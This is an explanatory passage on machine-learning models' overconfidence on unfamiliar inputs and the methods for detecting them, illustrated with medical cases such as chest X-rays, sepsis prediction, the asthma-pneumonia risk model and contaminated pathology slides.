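With two classes, a gap of 2 between their scores gives 88% confidence, a gap of 4 gives 98%, and a gap of 20 falls short of 100% by about two parts in a billion. Scores of 10 and 8 and scores of 1 and −1 both give 88%, so the probability does not show whether the network found strong evidence for both classes or hardly any for either.

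Training widens the gap between the right class's score and the other classes' scores on the training examples. The loss has no term for inputs that belong to none of the classes, so nothing in training keeps the gap between scores small for those inputs.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a common type, can become almost certain about inputs that are nothing like their training cases. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and inside each region every output score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

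Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along the ray from zero through x. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the ray eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there on, each score changes at a constant rate as α grows, and the gap between the highest score and the others widens at a constant rate too. If the gap in a two-class network starts at zero and grows by 0.1 per unit of α, confidence is 73% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 100. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays this rise in confidence.

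The theorem has three conditions. No two classes' scores may have identical slopes in the region where the ray ends up, which Hein and colleagues think is almost always true of a trained network. The result holds for almost every direction, except those where two classes tie for the fastest-rising score. The inputs must also be able to grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly apply to an X-ray. It is more relevant to a model that takes typed measurements, where a typing error can turn a weight of 70 kilograms into 70,000.

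Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on real images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They trained a second version on the same photographs plus noise images, and penalized it for confidence on the noise, including noise altered slightly to make the network as confident as possible. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

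| Test images | Mean confidence, ordinary training | Mean confidence, training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the ten classes | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other classes | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

The added training reduced confidence on noise to the lowest possible level and sharply reduced it on house numbers. It did not change confidence on photographs of other classes, which look most like the training images and are the most likely to appear in use.

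### Four ways to detect an unfamiliar input

A detector gives each input a familiarity score s(x) and flags it as unfamiliar if the score is below a threshold. The detector's AUROC measures how well the score ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. Researchers also report a miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

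The simplest detector is the **maximum softmax probability**:

s(x) = max over k of p_k(x)

It needs no extra computation and catches inputs that fall between the known classes, but it misses any unfamiliar input on which the network is confident. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the table, it had an AUROC of 0.850 on house numbers but missed 78.3% of them. It also flags familiar inputs that are hard to label. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked at photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, that show objects from several of its classes. Detectors based on a network's scores separated these familiar photographs from photographs of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

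The **energy score**, which Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), uses the size of the scores as well as the gap between them. The familiarity score is the negative of the energy:

s(x) = log[e^(f_1(x)) + … + e^(f_K(x))]

Scores of 10 and 8 give 10.13, while scores of 1 and −1 give 1.13, so this detector can distinguish two inputs to which softmax assigns the same probabilities. It catches inputs that provide little evidence for any class. It can fail badly far from the training data, because if even one class's score keeps rising along the ray in Hein and colleagues' proof, the detector rates the input as more and more familiar as it moves away. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet and found that detectors based on scores, including this one and the maximum softmax probability, had an average miss rate above 60%.

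The **Mahalanobis distance** ignores the scores and uses the network's features, the list of numbers φ(x) that it computes just before them. Developers record the mean μ_c of the features for each class c and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those means. Then

s(x) = −min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

This is the squared distance to the nearest class, measured in units of the usual spread. With a single feature, a deviation of 4 gives a squared distance of 4 if the standard deviation is 2, and 64 if it is 0.5. The detector flags an input whose features are far from every class, however confident the network is.

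Distance-based detection fails if the network never learned the features that make the input different. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not needed any feature that separates cats from dogs to tell cats from trucks, so the two animals' features overlapped, and the detector's AUROC was 0.537. Irrelevant features also add noise to the distance. When the researchers kept only the most useful directions among the features, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But they needed unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the best choice for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

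A **density model** learns the distribution of the inputs without using labels. The familiarity score is

s(x) = log p(x)

where p is the density the model has learned. This seems to match the definition of an unfamiliar input, and it does not depend on what a classifier needed to learn. Yet Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs rated house numbers as more likely than the photographs themselves. They concluded that the models seemed to capture low-level statistics of the images and not what the images show.

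A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density of an image would then be a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. That sum is about 3,072 for a typical image and 0 for a flat grey one, so the grey image has a log density about 1,536 higher, even though the distribution would practically never produce it. The grey image is at the centre of the distribution, where the density is highest, but almost all images lie far from the centre because the volume there is so much greater. House numbers have a similar average colour to the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around it, which puts them nearer the centre.

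Even a perfect density model is not always the best detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar and unfamiliar values follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, respectively, and a variance of 1. Scoring each value by its true density under the familiar distribution gives an AUROC of 0.86. Treating larger values as less familiar gives 0.92, because the unfamiliar values lie mostly on one side, but a developer who has never seen an unfamiliar value cannot know which side that is.

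### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Whether an input is unfamiliar and whether the prediction is wrong are separate questions. All four combinations occur in the pneumonia example:

| | Prediction is right | Prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A typical case with a clear shadow | An early case that looks like a healthy lung |
| Unfamiliar input | A clear shadow on an image from a new scanner | Pneumonia without fever in a patient on steroids |

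A hospital that rejected every unfamiliar input would discard the model's correct answers on scans from the new scanner and still miss the early case. If it instead accepted every input on which the model was confident, it would miss the patient on steroids if the model confidently rated her low-risk.

Li and colleagues base their criticism of detectors on this distinction. They argue that a classifier's probabilities measure uncertainty about which known class to choose, and that distances between features measure whether the features are unusual. Neither quantity is the probability that an input came from a different distribution. In their view, this mismatch causes errors that a better scoring formula cannot remove, because training does not require a classifier to learn what separates its classes from everything else.

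One of several proposed ways to detect unfamiliar inputs is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that fit the training data equally well, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of unfamiliarity. But collecting more familiar data makes the networks agree more, even though an unfamiliar input remains just as unfamiliar. In an experiment with a statistical approximation to such an ensemble, detection got worse as the training set grew.

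Another remedy is to show the network unfamiliar images during training. Li and colleagues trained a network on the classes "keyboard" and "porcupine", plus a third class for everything else, which contained cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A related method, outlier exposure, trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on a chosen set of unfamiliar images. It improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the known classes, which would make it a poor choice for a hospital whose new scanner changes how its images look.

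Improving a network's accuracy is not a dependable way to improve detection either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same design but different training, and found that a network's accuracy did not reliably predict how well the detectors worked on it.

### Is detection possible in principle?

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved that in several scenarios, a method trained only on familiar cases cannot approach the best possible detector, however many cases it gets. The paper continues work that Fang and others published in 2022.

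Unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect when they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose that a fifth of familiar patients and a fifth of unfamiliar ones have the same records, and let α be the share of unfamiliar patients in use. A detector that accepts the shared records misclassifies 0.2 × α of all patients, and one that rejects them misclassifies 0.2 × (1 − α). If α is 10%, the error rate is 2% for accepting and 18% for rejecting. If α is 90%, the rates are reversed. Familiar training cases contain no information about α, so we can't tell from them which detector is better, however many we have.

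The 2022 work expressed this as a necessary condition for detection to be learnable. The lowest achievable error on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs must equal the weighted average of the lowest errors on each group alone. In the example, accepting everyone gives no errors on familiar patients, and rejecting everyone gives none on unfamiliar patients, so the weighted average is zero. But with equal numbers of each, the best detector makes errors on 10% of patients, so the condition is not met.

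Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that detection works reasonably well in practice and that the existing theory is too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, which requires one number of training cases to suffice in every situation, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may vary. Several negative results become positive under the weaker requirement, but a hospital would not know in advance how many cases it needed.

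A different reply is that some apparent failures come from faulty benchmarks. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector that had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than chance. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but memos were in both the network's training data and the examples that defined "familiar" for the detector. After Balachandran removed the memos from both and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. He then checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets for the same mistake. Only one pair raised a warning, which he attributes to a hard comparison rather than a faulty benchmark, so this mistake is unlikely to explain the failures that Li and colleagues report.

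His corrected tests support much of their argument. In 19 settings without the mistake, a classifier given labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated the two with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector given only familiar examples did as well. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and nobody appears to have repeated it.

How well detection works also depends on how much the inputs differ from the training data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied networks trained on a single domain, as most narrow models are. The researchers applied the Mahalanobis distance to the features of a separate "teacher" network. Across eight benchmarks, this method missed an average of 1.09% of inputs from other domains and 81.21% of inputs from unseen classes in the same domain. A similar detector in a hospital might well flag a photograph of a car but miss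 a chest X-ray showing a disease absent from the training data.

### Abstaining at a known rate

Abstention means that a model declines to predict and passes the case to a person. Conformal prediction offers a way to choose the threshold for abstention. Developers set aside n familiar cases, called calibration cases, and compute for each a score of how unusual it is, such as the Mahalanobis distance. For a new case they compute the same score and then

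p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

If one of 99 calibration cases is as extreme as the new case, p = (1 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.02. This is below 0.05, so the model abstains at the 5% level. If five were as extreme, p would be 0.06 and the model would predict. The test needs at least 19 calibration cases, because with fewer, p can never be as low as 0.05.

If the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, it is equally likely to have any rank when all n + 1 cases are ordered by score. The chance that it falls in the most extreme 5% is therefore at most 5%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score.

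Conformal abstention guarantees only a limit on how often the model rejects familiar cases. If the score were a random number unrelated to the patient, the model would still meet the guarantee by rejecting about 5% of familiar patients, but it would also reject only about 5% of unfamiliar ones. How many unfamiliar inputs it catches depends entirely on how well the detector that supplies the score separates them from familiar ones. The method also does not ensure that predictions on the accepted cases are right.

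### COMPOSER and the answer "indeterminate"

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a system that predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect it. Every hour, COMPOSER takes in 40 variables, such as heart rate, laboratory results and age. It gives less weight to older measurements, and a network compresses the record into a shorter list of numbers.

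COMPOSER then compares that list with two reference sets from its training data, one of septic and one of non-septic cases. It treats each list as a vector and rates a record as more unusual the lower its cosine similarity to the records in a set. For each set, it calculates p as the share of reference cases at least as unusual as the new record, without the added 1s in the formula above. If p is above 0.05 for either set, COMPOSER goes on to predict sepsis; otherwise it returns "indeterminate". Using two sets keeps it from rejecting septic patients just because they look different from the much larger group of non-septic ones.

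The researchers developed COMPOSER at one US hospital system and also tested it at another, using data from 515,720 patients in total. Its AUROC, calculated under rules that imitate how staff would receive alarms, was 0.925–0.953 in intensive care and 0.938–0.945 in emergency departments. Over more than 6 million hourly predictions, it returned "indeterminate" for roughly 20% of non-septic hours and 8% of septic ones. It abstained throughout the illness for only 1.1% of septic patients (the median across patient groups).

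These rejection rates are far above 5%, even at the hospital system that supplied the training data. One likely reason is that the researchers selected the reference cases by how much data was missing and how well the model predicted them, rather than at random, and chose cut-offs that favoured catching sepsis. An ordinary patient with many missing values therefore does not come from the same distribution as the reference set, so the 5% guarantee does not apply. The rule may still be useful, but the hospital has to measure its error rate.

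In the second system's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a plain neural network with the same input variables. Shashikumar and colleagues credit abstention with the reduction, but the plain network also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of older measurements, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of abstaining. The reported positive predictive values, 24.3% and 23.0%, are also hard to reconcile with the false alarm rates. If they are based on the same alarms, true alarms must have fallen by almost the same proportion as false ones, which does not fit a comparison at a fixed sensitivity of 80%.

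Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious what staff should do with an "indeterminate" patient. They suggest separating cases with missing data, for which a clinician could order more tests, and updating the model when its rate of abstention rises. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, which describes a successor, COMPOSER-LLM, reports that sepsis deaths later fell by a relative 17% at two emergency departments using COMPOSER.

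### Detecting failure without labels

A hospital may care less about whether each patient is unfamiliar than about whether the model has become less accurate, which it cannot measure directly until it has labels for the new cases. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor called D3M that checks batches of unlabelled cases for indirect signs of failure. D3M is designed to raise an alarm when a shift in the data makes the model less accurate, but not when the patients change and the predictions remain good.

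Instead of a single set of final scores, the network learns a probability distribution over possible scores for each case. The monitor draws K alternative sets of predictions from it and compares each with the model's usual predictions. For a batch of m cases, it records the largest rate of disagreement:

φ = max over k of (number of cases on which set k disagrees with the usual prediction) / m

Before deployment, the developers calculate φ for many batches of familiar cases. After deployment, the monitor raises an alarm if φ for a new batch exceeds a high quantile of those values. If the threshold is the 90% quantile, about one familiar batch in ten triggers a false alarm. If that threshold is 0.20 and the most divergent set disagrees on 14 of 50 new patients, φ is 0.28, so the monitor raises an alarm.

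The researchers tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy and compared it with Detectron, an earlier monitor that needs the training data and further training during use. These are the shares of harmful shifts that each detected:

| Shift | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 10 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
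| Newly collected everyday photographs | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Lymph-node slides from other hospitals | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

D3M did about as well as Detectron without keeping any patient records from training, which may matter for privacy. But its results were unstable. On 50 heart disease cases, the standard deviation over ten runs was 33 percentage points.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model on general medical admissions from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed on later patients, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test batches, performance dropped, and both D3M and the other methods detected the drop.

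The researchers prove that D3M works under certain assumptions about the shift. Such assumptions are necessary because D3M can miss failures caused by shortcuts. All K sets of predictions depend on the same underlying features. If those features capture the scanner marker and little else, the sets will agree at the second hospital even though half their answers are wrong.

### Saliency maps at a new hospital

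Developers often show a saliency map beside a prediction, hoping that a radiologist will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether the maps can be used to identify which individual predictions are wrong. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on the NIH X-rays, then tested both on further NIH images and on images from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted each pair of an X-ray and a possible finding as one decision, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network.

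They scored each map by dividing the share of its highlighting that fell inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the highlighting, the score is 1.5. Highlighting spread evenly over the image gives a score of 1. They measured confidence as the distance between the network's output and its threshold for reporting a finding.

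Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported were false, depending on the network and site. The table shows how well each measure separated correct from false findings for the convolutional network, as an AUROC:

| Site | Map score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Adding the map score to an error detector based on confidence did not improve its AUROC by more than 0.011 for either network, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, it reduced the AUROC by 0.023. At NIH, maps more concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors, so the combined detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, more concentrated maps were associated with fewer errors. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal comes from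 differences in which findings the network reported at each hospital.

A false finding can produce a sensible-looking map because whatever misled the network is often inside the chest, as a real finding would be. The test covered only one way of summarising a map, and no radiologists read the maps, so an expert might still notice something the score misses.

Low confidence was the most reliable sign of error overall, though a modest one. Keeping only the more confident half of the convolutional network's reported findings in Hanoi lowered the share of false findings from 56.6% to 42.1%. This is compatible with the results on house numbers and noise because these images were ordinary chest X-rays from new hospitals, and the task was to find wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar kinds of images.

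The thresholds transferred badly. At Stanford, the convolutional network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs (edema) fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at the threshold set on NIH images, although its AUROC for edema was still 0.83. The network ranked patients reasonably well but almost never scored those with edema high enough to report it. Chapagai and colleagues therefore recommend that a new hospital use its labelled cases to reset the thresholds and confidence scores before using any to check saliency maps.

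## Knowledge that the training data does not contain

Labelled cases from a new hospital can correct the thresholds of a model trained at another hospital, but they cannot supply a fact that neither hospital records. Clinicians seldom write down what every colleague already knows. They also treat dangerous conditions quickly, so the records contain few examples of what happens without prompt treatment.

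### What records leave out

Much of the work on extracting knowledge from text assumes that people write about things roughly as often as they happen. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) questioned this assumption in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* and called the mismatch reporting bias. One of their hypotheses, listed in Rudinger's (2017) lecture slides, is that the more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it their main point. Everyone breathes and hardly anyone commits murder, but people write about murder far more often than those frequencies would suggest.

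Collecting more text does not remove reporting bias, because the new writers leave out the same things. Language models partly compensate for it. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the models are better at estimating how plausible common but unmentioned events are. But the models also overestimated the plausibility of very rare events, which amplified the bias already in their training text.

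Medical records have a similar gap. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) studied 14,199 pneumonia patients, 91% of whom had a heart rate recorded as 0, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes almost every healthy adult. Most patients also had a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, and the model associated that 0 with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that physicians tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. If so, the missing result gives the model some information about the physician's impression of the patient, which the record does not otherwise contain.

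Dangerous states are also rare in records. If a patient's breathing slows to four breaths a minute, staff intervene at once, so almost no record shows two days of breathing at that rate. Some diseases are uncommon in their worst form. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) used a US cancer registry with 81,749 cases of grade 3 breast cancer but only 3,002 of grade 4. The researchers took the records of patients who had died and changed the grade. Their network raised an alarm for 65.8% of these records at grade 3 and 63.9% at grade 4, even though grade 4 cancer grows faster.

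Treatment changes the outcomes in patient records. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (2026) reports that deteriorating ward patients tend to do better with early, appropriate treatment. A model trained on their outcomes learns the combined effect of the illness and the treatment.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a project at several US institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. On one dataset, neural networks had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

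Another method in the project, which produced rules that people could read, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of dying below that of other pneumonia patients. But a model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home.

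Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma. Without intensive care, 20% of the asthmatics and 10% of the others would die. The hospital sends every asthmatic to intensive care and nobody else:

| | Patients | Deaths without intensive care | Recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |
| No asthma | 900 | 90 (10%) | 90 (10%) |

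A model trained on the recorded deaths predicts a 5% risk of death for asthmatics and 10% for everyone else. If the hospital sends home every patient with a predicted risk below 8%, it sends home all the asthmatics, and 20 of them die instead of 5.

Testing on held-out cases would not reveal the problem, because about 5% of the held-out asthmatics also died, so the model's predictions for asthmatics are well calibrated. External validation would not reveal it either if the second hospital also sends asthmatics to intensive care. Asthma does affect a patient's chances, unlike the scanner marker, which is a shortcut, but the model has the effect of asthma backwards for the decision at hand.

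### Predicting under current care and without it

The model estimates how many similar patients die under the care they now receive. For asthmatics that is 5%, which is the right figure for a hospital forecasting next year's deaths with no change in its practice. To decide whom to send home, the hospital needs to know how many would die without intensive care, which is 20% for asthmatics.

Let s be the share of asthmatics who go to intensive care, r₁ the death rate among those who go, and r₀ the death rate among those who don't. Then

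recorded risk = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀

In the example, s = 1, so r₀ drops out of the equation. The records would look the same whether r₀ were 2% or 90%, so more patients from this hospital would not help estimate r₀.

If the hospital had kept 10 of the 100 asthmatics out of intensive care, the recorded risk would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%, and developers could estimate r₀ from those 10. But ten patients are a very small sample, and physicians would probably have chosen the ones who looked least ill, whose death rate would understate the danger to the rest. Assigning patients to care at random would remove this bias, but as Caruana and colleagues point out, it is usually unethical.

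Using the model also changes the data. Once the hospital sends asthmatics home, their death rate rises from 5% to 20%, which is a concept shift caused by the model. A model retrained on the new records would send them back to intensive care, their recorded death rate would fall to 5% again, and the next retrained model would repeat the original mistake.

The researchers in the 1990s knew they could repair the neural networks by removing the asthma column, retraining without asthmatics, or relabelling every asthmatic as a death. But they could not inspect the networks for similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received more aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned from this that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers decided to use logistic regression on patients instead, although it was less accurate. It had also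 learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

### Testing models on made-up patients

Researchers found the asthma pattern because one method printed its rules. Pias and colleagues instead looked for missing medical knowledge by inventing patients whose condition a doctor would recognise as dangerous.

The researchers trained models to predict death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. They used 21,139 stays from a public database, 13.2% of which ended in death. To create test patients, they took the records of five real patients who had survived and had healthy vital signs. In each test, they replaced one or more signs with dangerously high or low values for all 48 hours and left the rest of the record unchanged. They counted a model as detecting the danger if its predicted risk exceeded an alarm threshold, which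 was 0.22 in tests that changed only one sign.

The three main models were logistic regression, an LSTM (long short-term memory network, which reads the record hour by hour and carries a summary forward), and a channel-wise LSTM, which first processes each sign separately. These are the shares of critical cases they recognised:

| Model | One abnormal sign | Several abnormal signs |
|---|---|---|
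| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% |

Logistic regression did badly partly because it gives each input a single weight, so the predicted risk can only rise or only fall as that input increases. Blood pressure is dangerous at both extremes, but the model could assign a high risk to only one of them. It also had negative weights for 13 of the 17 signs. When the researchers raised six signs to dangerous levels together, the model always predicted a lower risk than for the healthy patient they had started from.

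The researchers also varied scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds up ratings of a patient's eye, movement and speech responses to give a total between 3 (deep coma) and 15 (fully awake). Two test patients with moderate injuries had full marks for eyes and speech and differed only in movement. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk of 0.58 for the patient with a movement score of 3 (12 in total), but 0.01 for the patient with a movement score of 1 (10 in total), whose injury was worse.

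The abstract states that the models missed 66% of injuries, but the paper does not explain which tests and models this figure combines. Virginia Tech's press release, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, used this figure to claim that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed if current models were put to use. The experiment does not support that claim, because the researchers trained the models themselves and tested them on patients they had made up.

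The labels are a more serious problem. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the 177,507 test cases. The researchers inferred the other labels from published normal ranges, and labelled a patient as a death if a sign stayed at a critical level. But one abnormal sign does not mean a patient will die. If the true risk for a patient with high blood sugar and otherwise healthy signs were 10%, a model with an alarm threshold of 0.22 would be right not to raise an alarm, but the test would count this as a failure. The percentages in the table therefore measure agreement with this rule rather than with patients' actual outcomes.

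Many of the test patients would also be very unusual in real life. Someone whose oxygen level stays dangerously low for two days is very unlikely to have a calm pulse and normal breathing throughout. On a measure of the distance between distributions, the cases with several abnormal signs were 33.4 from the training data, compared with 12.4 for ordinary held-out cases. Some errors may therefore be the usual failure on unfamiliar inputs, although Pias and colleagues reply that such patients could still turn up at a hospital.

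The networks were also small. The LSTM had 7,569 adjustable parameters and the channel-wise version had 153,025. A transformer (a newer type of network) with about 294,000 parameters responded to more of the abnormal signs but still missed very slow breathing and high fever. The result is not good evidence about much larger models trained on much more data.

The 12 cases with worsening signs have better labels, because both doctors confirmed that all of them should get a high predicted risk. The researchers made the cases by changing a healthy record step by step in the direction that most increased the LSTM's error. The LSTM recognised 8 of the 12, and the other two models recognised 4 each. The sample is tiny, and the cases depend on the LSTM used to make them.

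The coma-scale result is the most convincing because it does not depend on any label. Losing more movement should not make the predicted risk 58 times lower, whatever the two patients' true risks are. Patients who talk normally but do not move at all are rare, so the network probably had few examples to learn from. A doctor would suspect a spinal injury or a mistake in the record, and would not conclude that the patient was safe.

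Pias and colleagues also tried to fix the models by giving deaths more weight in training or generating artificial death records from the real ones. Neither helped much. Both methods reuse the deaths already recorded, which do not cover the missing states.

### Tissue from another patient

Pathologists learn early in their training that a slide sometimes contains tissue from another patient. A fragment can come loose in a shared water bath or stick to a poorly cleaned tool. *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models* (Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues, 2023) cites work that found such contaminants on up to 3% of slides, averaging about 1 square millimetre in size. Northwestern University's *When lab-trained AI meets the real world, 'mistakes can happen'* reports that a pathologist who examines 80 to 100 slides a day can expect two or three with foreign tissue.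 A pathologist who sees prostate tissue on a placenta slide knows it does not belong there and ignores it.

Irmakci and colleagues trained four models, three for placentas and one for prostate biopsies, and tested what foreign tissue does to them. A digital slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into N small patches, and a network turns each patch i into a list of numbers, h_i. The model then combines the patches by attention pooling:

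s_i = tanh(V h_i) · sigmoid(U h_i)

a_i = e^(s_i) / [e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_N)]

z = a_1 h_1 + … + a_N h_N

V and U are tables of weights that the model learns in training. Multiplying h_i by V and by U gives two lists of 256 numbers. Tanh squeezes the first list into the range −1 to 1, and sigmoid squeezes the second into the range 0 to 1. The dot product then multiplies the two lists in pairs and adds up the results to give the patch's score, s_i. The second line turns the scores into attention weights a_i, which are positive and add up to 1. The diagnosis depends only on z, the weighted average.

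Attention pooling lets a model concentrate on a small tumour in a large slide. But because the weights add up to 1, any weight on foreign tissue reduces the weight on the patient's own. In an invented example, a slide has 100 patches of placenta, each with a score of 0, and 10 contaminating patches of bladder. If the bladder patches also score 0, they receive 10/110, or 9%, of the attention. If they score 2, they receive 10e² / (100 + 10e²), or 42%. The placenta patches are unchanged, but their share of the average falls from 100% without the bladder patches to 58% with them.

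A model trained only on placentas never scores bladder tissue during training, so nothing in its training keeps that score low. It also cannot give a patch a weight of exactly zero or reject the whole slide. If a slide contained only bladder tissue, the weights would still add up to 1 and the model would still output a placental diagnosis.

In the experiments, the researchers added patches from other slides to the patient's own patches without covering or altering any of them. Contamination of 10% means 10 foreign patches for every 100 of the patient's. Each model made more errors with at least one kind of foreign tissue:

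| Task | Measure | No contamination | With contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting damaged blood vessels in the placenta | Balanced accuracy (mean of sensitivity and specificity) | 0.74 | 0.69 with 1% prostate; near chance with 10% |
| Estimating the length of the pregnancy | Mean error | 1.66 weeks | 2.37 weeks with 5% bladder; 3.36 with 10% |
| Classifying visible damage to the placenta | Slides wrongly classified as blood clots | 4 | 26.5 with 20% blood; 64.2 with 70% |
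| Detecting prostate cancer | False positives among 314 cancer-free cases | 20 | 51 with 10% bladder; 197 with 100% |

The fractions are averages over repeated random draws. The abstract by Irmakci and colleagues differs from these results in several places, and the differences remain in the version that *Modern Pathology* published in 2024. The abstract gives the mean error without contamination as 1.626 weeks instead of 1.66, and attributes the error of 2.37 weeks to 10% bladder tissue instead of 5%. It also describes blood as causing the model to miss clots, whereas in the results blood caused the model to detect clots that were not there.

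The researchers then picked the ten bladder patches that received the most attention from the prostate model and added them to every biopsy. Together the patches covered 0.033 square millimetres, about a thirtieth of the average contaminant's area, but they produced false positives in 97% of cancer-free cases. This is a worst case, since a real fragment would seldom consist of the ten most misleading patches on a slide.

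High attention did not always lead to errors. The model that estimated the length of pregnancy gave a lot of weight to umbilical cord, but its estimates hardly changed. A foreign patch that gets high attention causes an error only if it also pulls the average z towards a different answer.

The study used one slide for each kind of foreign tissue, so a different bladder slide might do more or less harm. A fragment of 1 square millimetre is also much less than 10% of a placenta section, although it can be a large share of a thin needle biopsy. But laboratories often submit blood along with the placenta, and it can make up a third of the tissue on the slide.

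Filtering slides before they reach the model only partly solves the problem. *SliDL* (Berman, Orchard and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter that sorts patches into tissue, background and artefacts such as pen marks and bubbles. Another tool, GrandQC, marks blurred areas and folded tissue (illustrated in Borrecho, 2026). SliDL's filter has no category for tissue from another patient, so a clean piece of bladder on a placenta slide would count as tissue. Irmakci and colleagues argue that a filter able to recognise every tissue in every state of disease would make the specialised model unnecessary, but a filter may not need to recognise that much. One for placenta slides that caught only bladder, prostate and blood would have prevented most of the errors in the table, although it would need regular checks that it wasn't discarding unusual placentas.

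### Impossible values and wrong units

Records also contain numbers that cannot be literally true. A heart rate of 0 would mean that the heart had stopped, but 91% of the pneumonia patients had that value. Anyone who works in a hospital would realise that it must be a code. A model treats it as an ordinary number, and in these data most patients with that value were in no special danger.

Such a code works only where staff follow the same convention. Suppose a second hospital records every patient's actual heart rate. A healthy rate of 80 is an unfamiliar input there, because the training data had no values between 40 and 120. This can happen even if the patients at the two hospitals are alike and only the nurses' way of recording heart rates differs.

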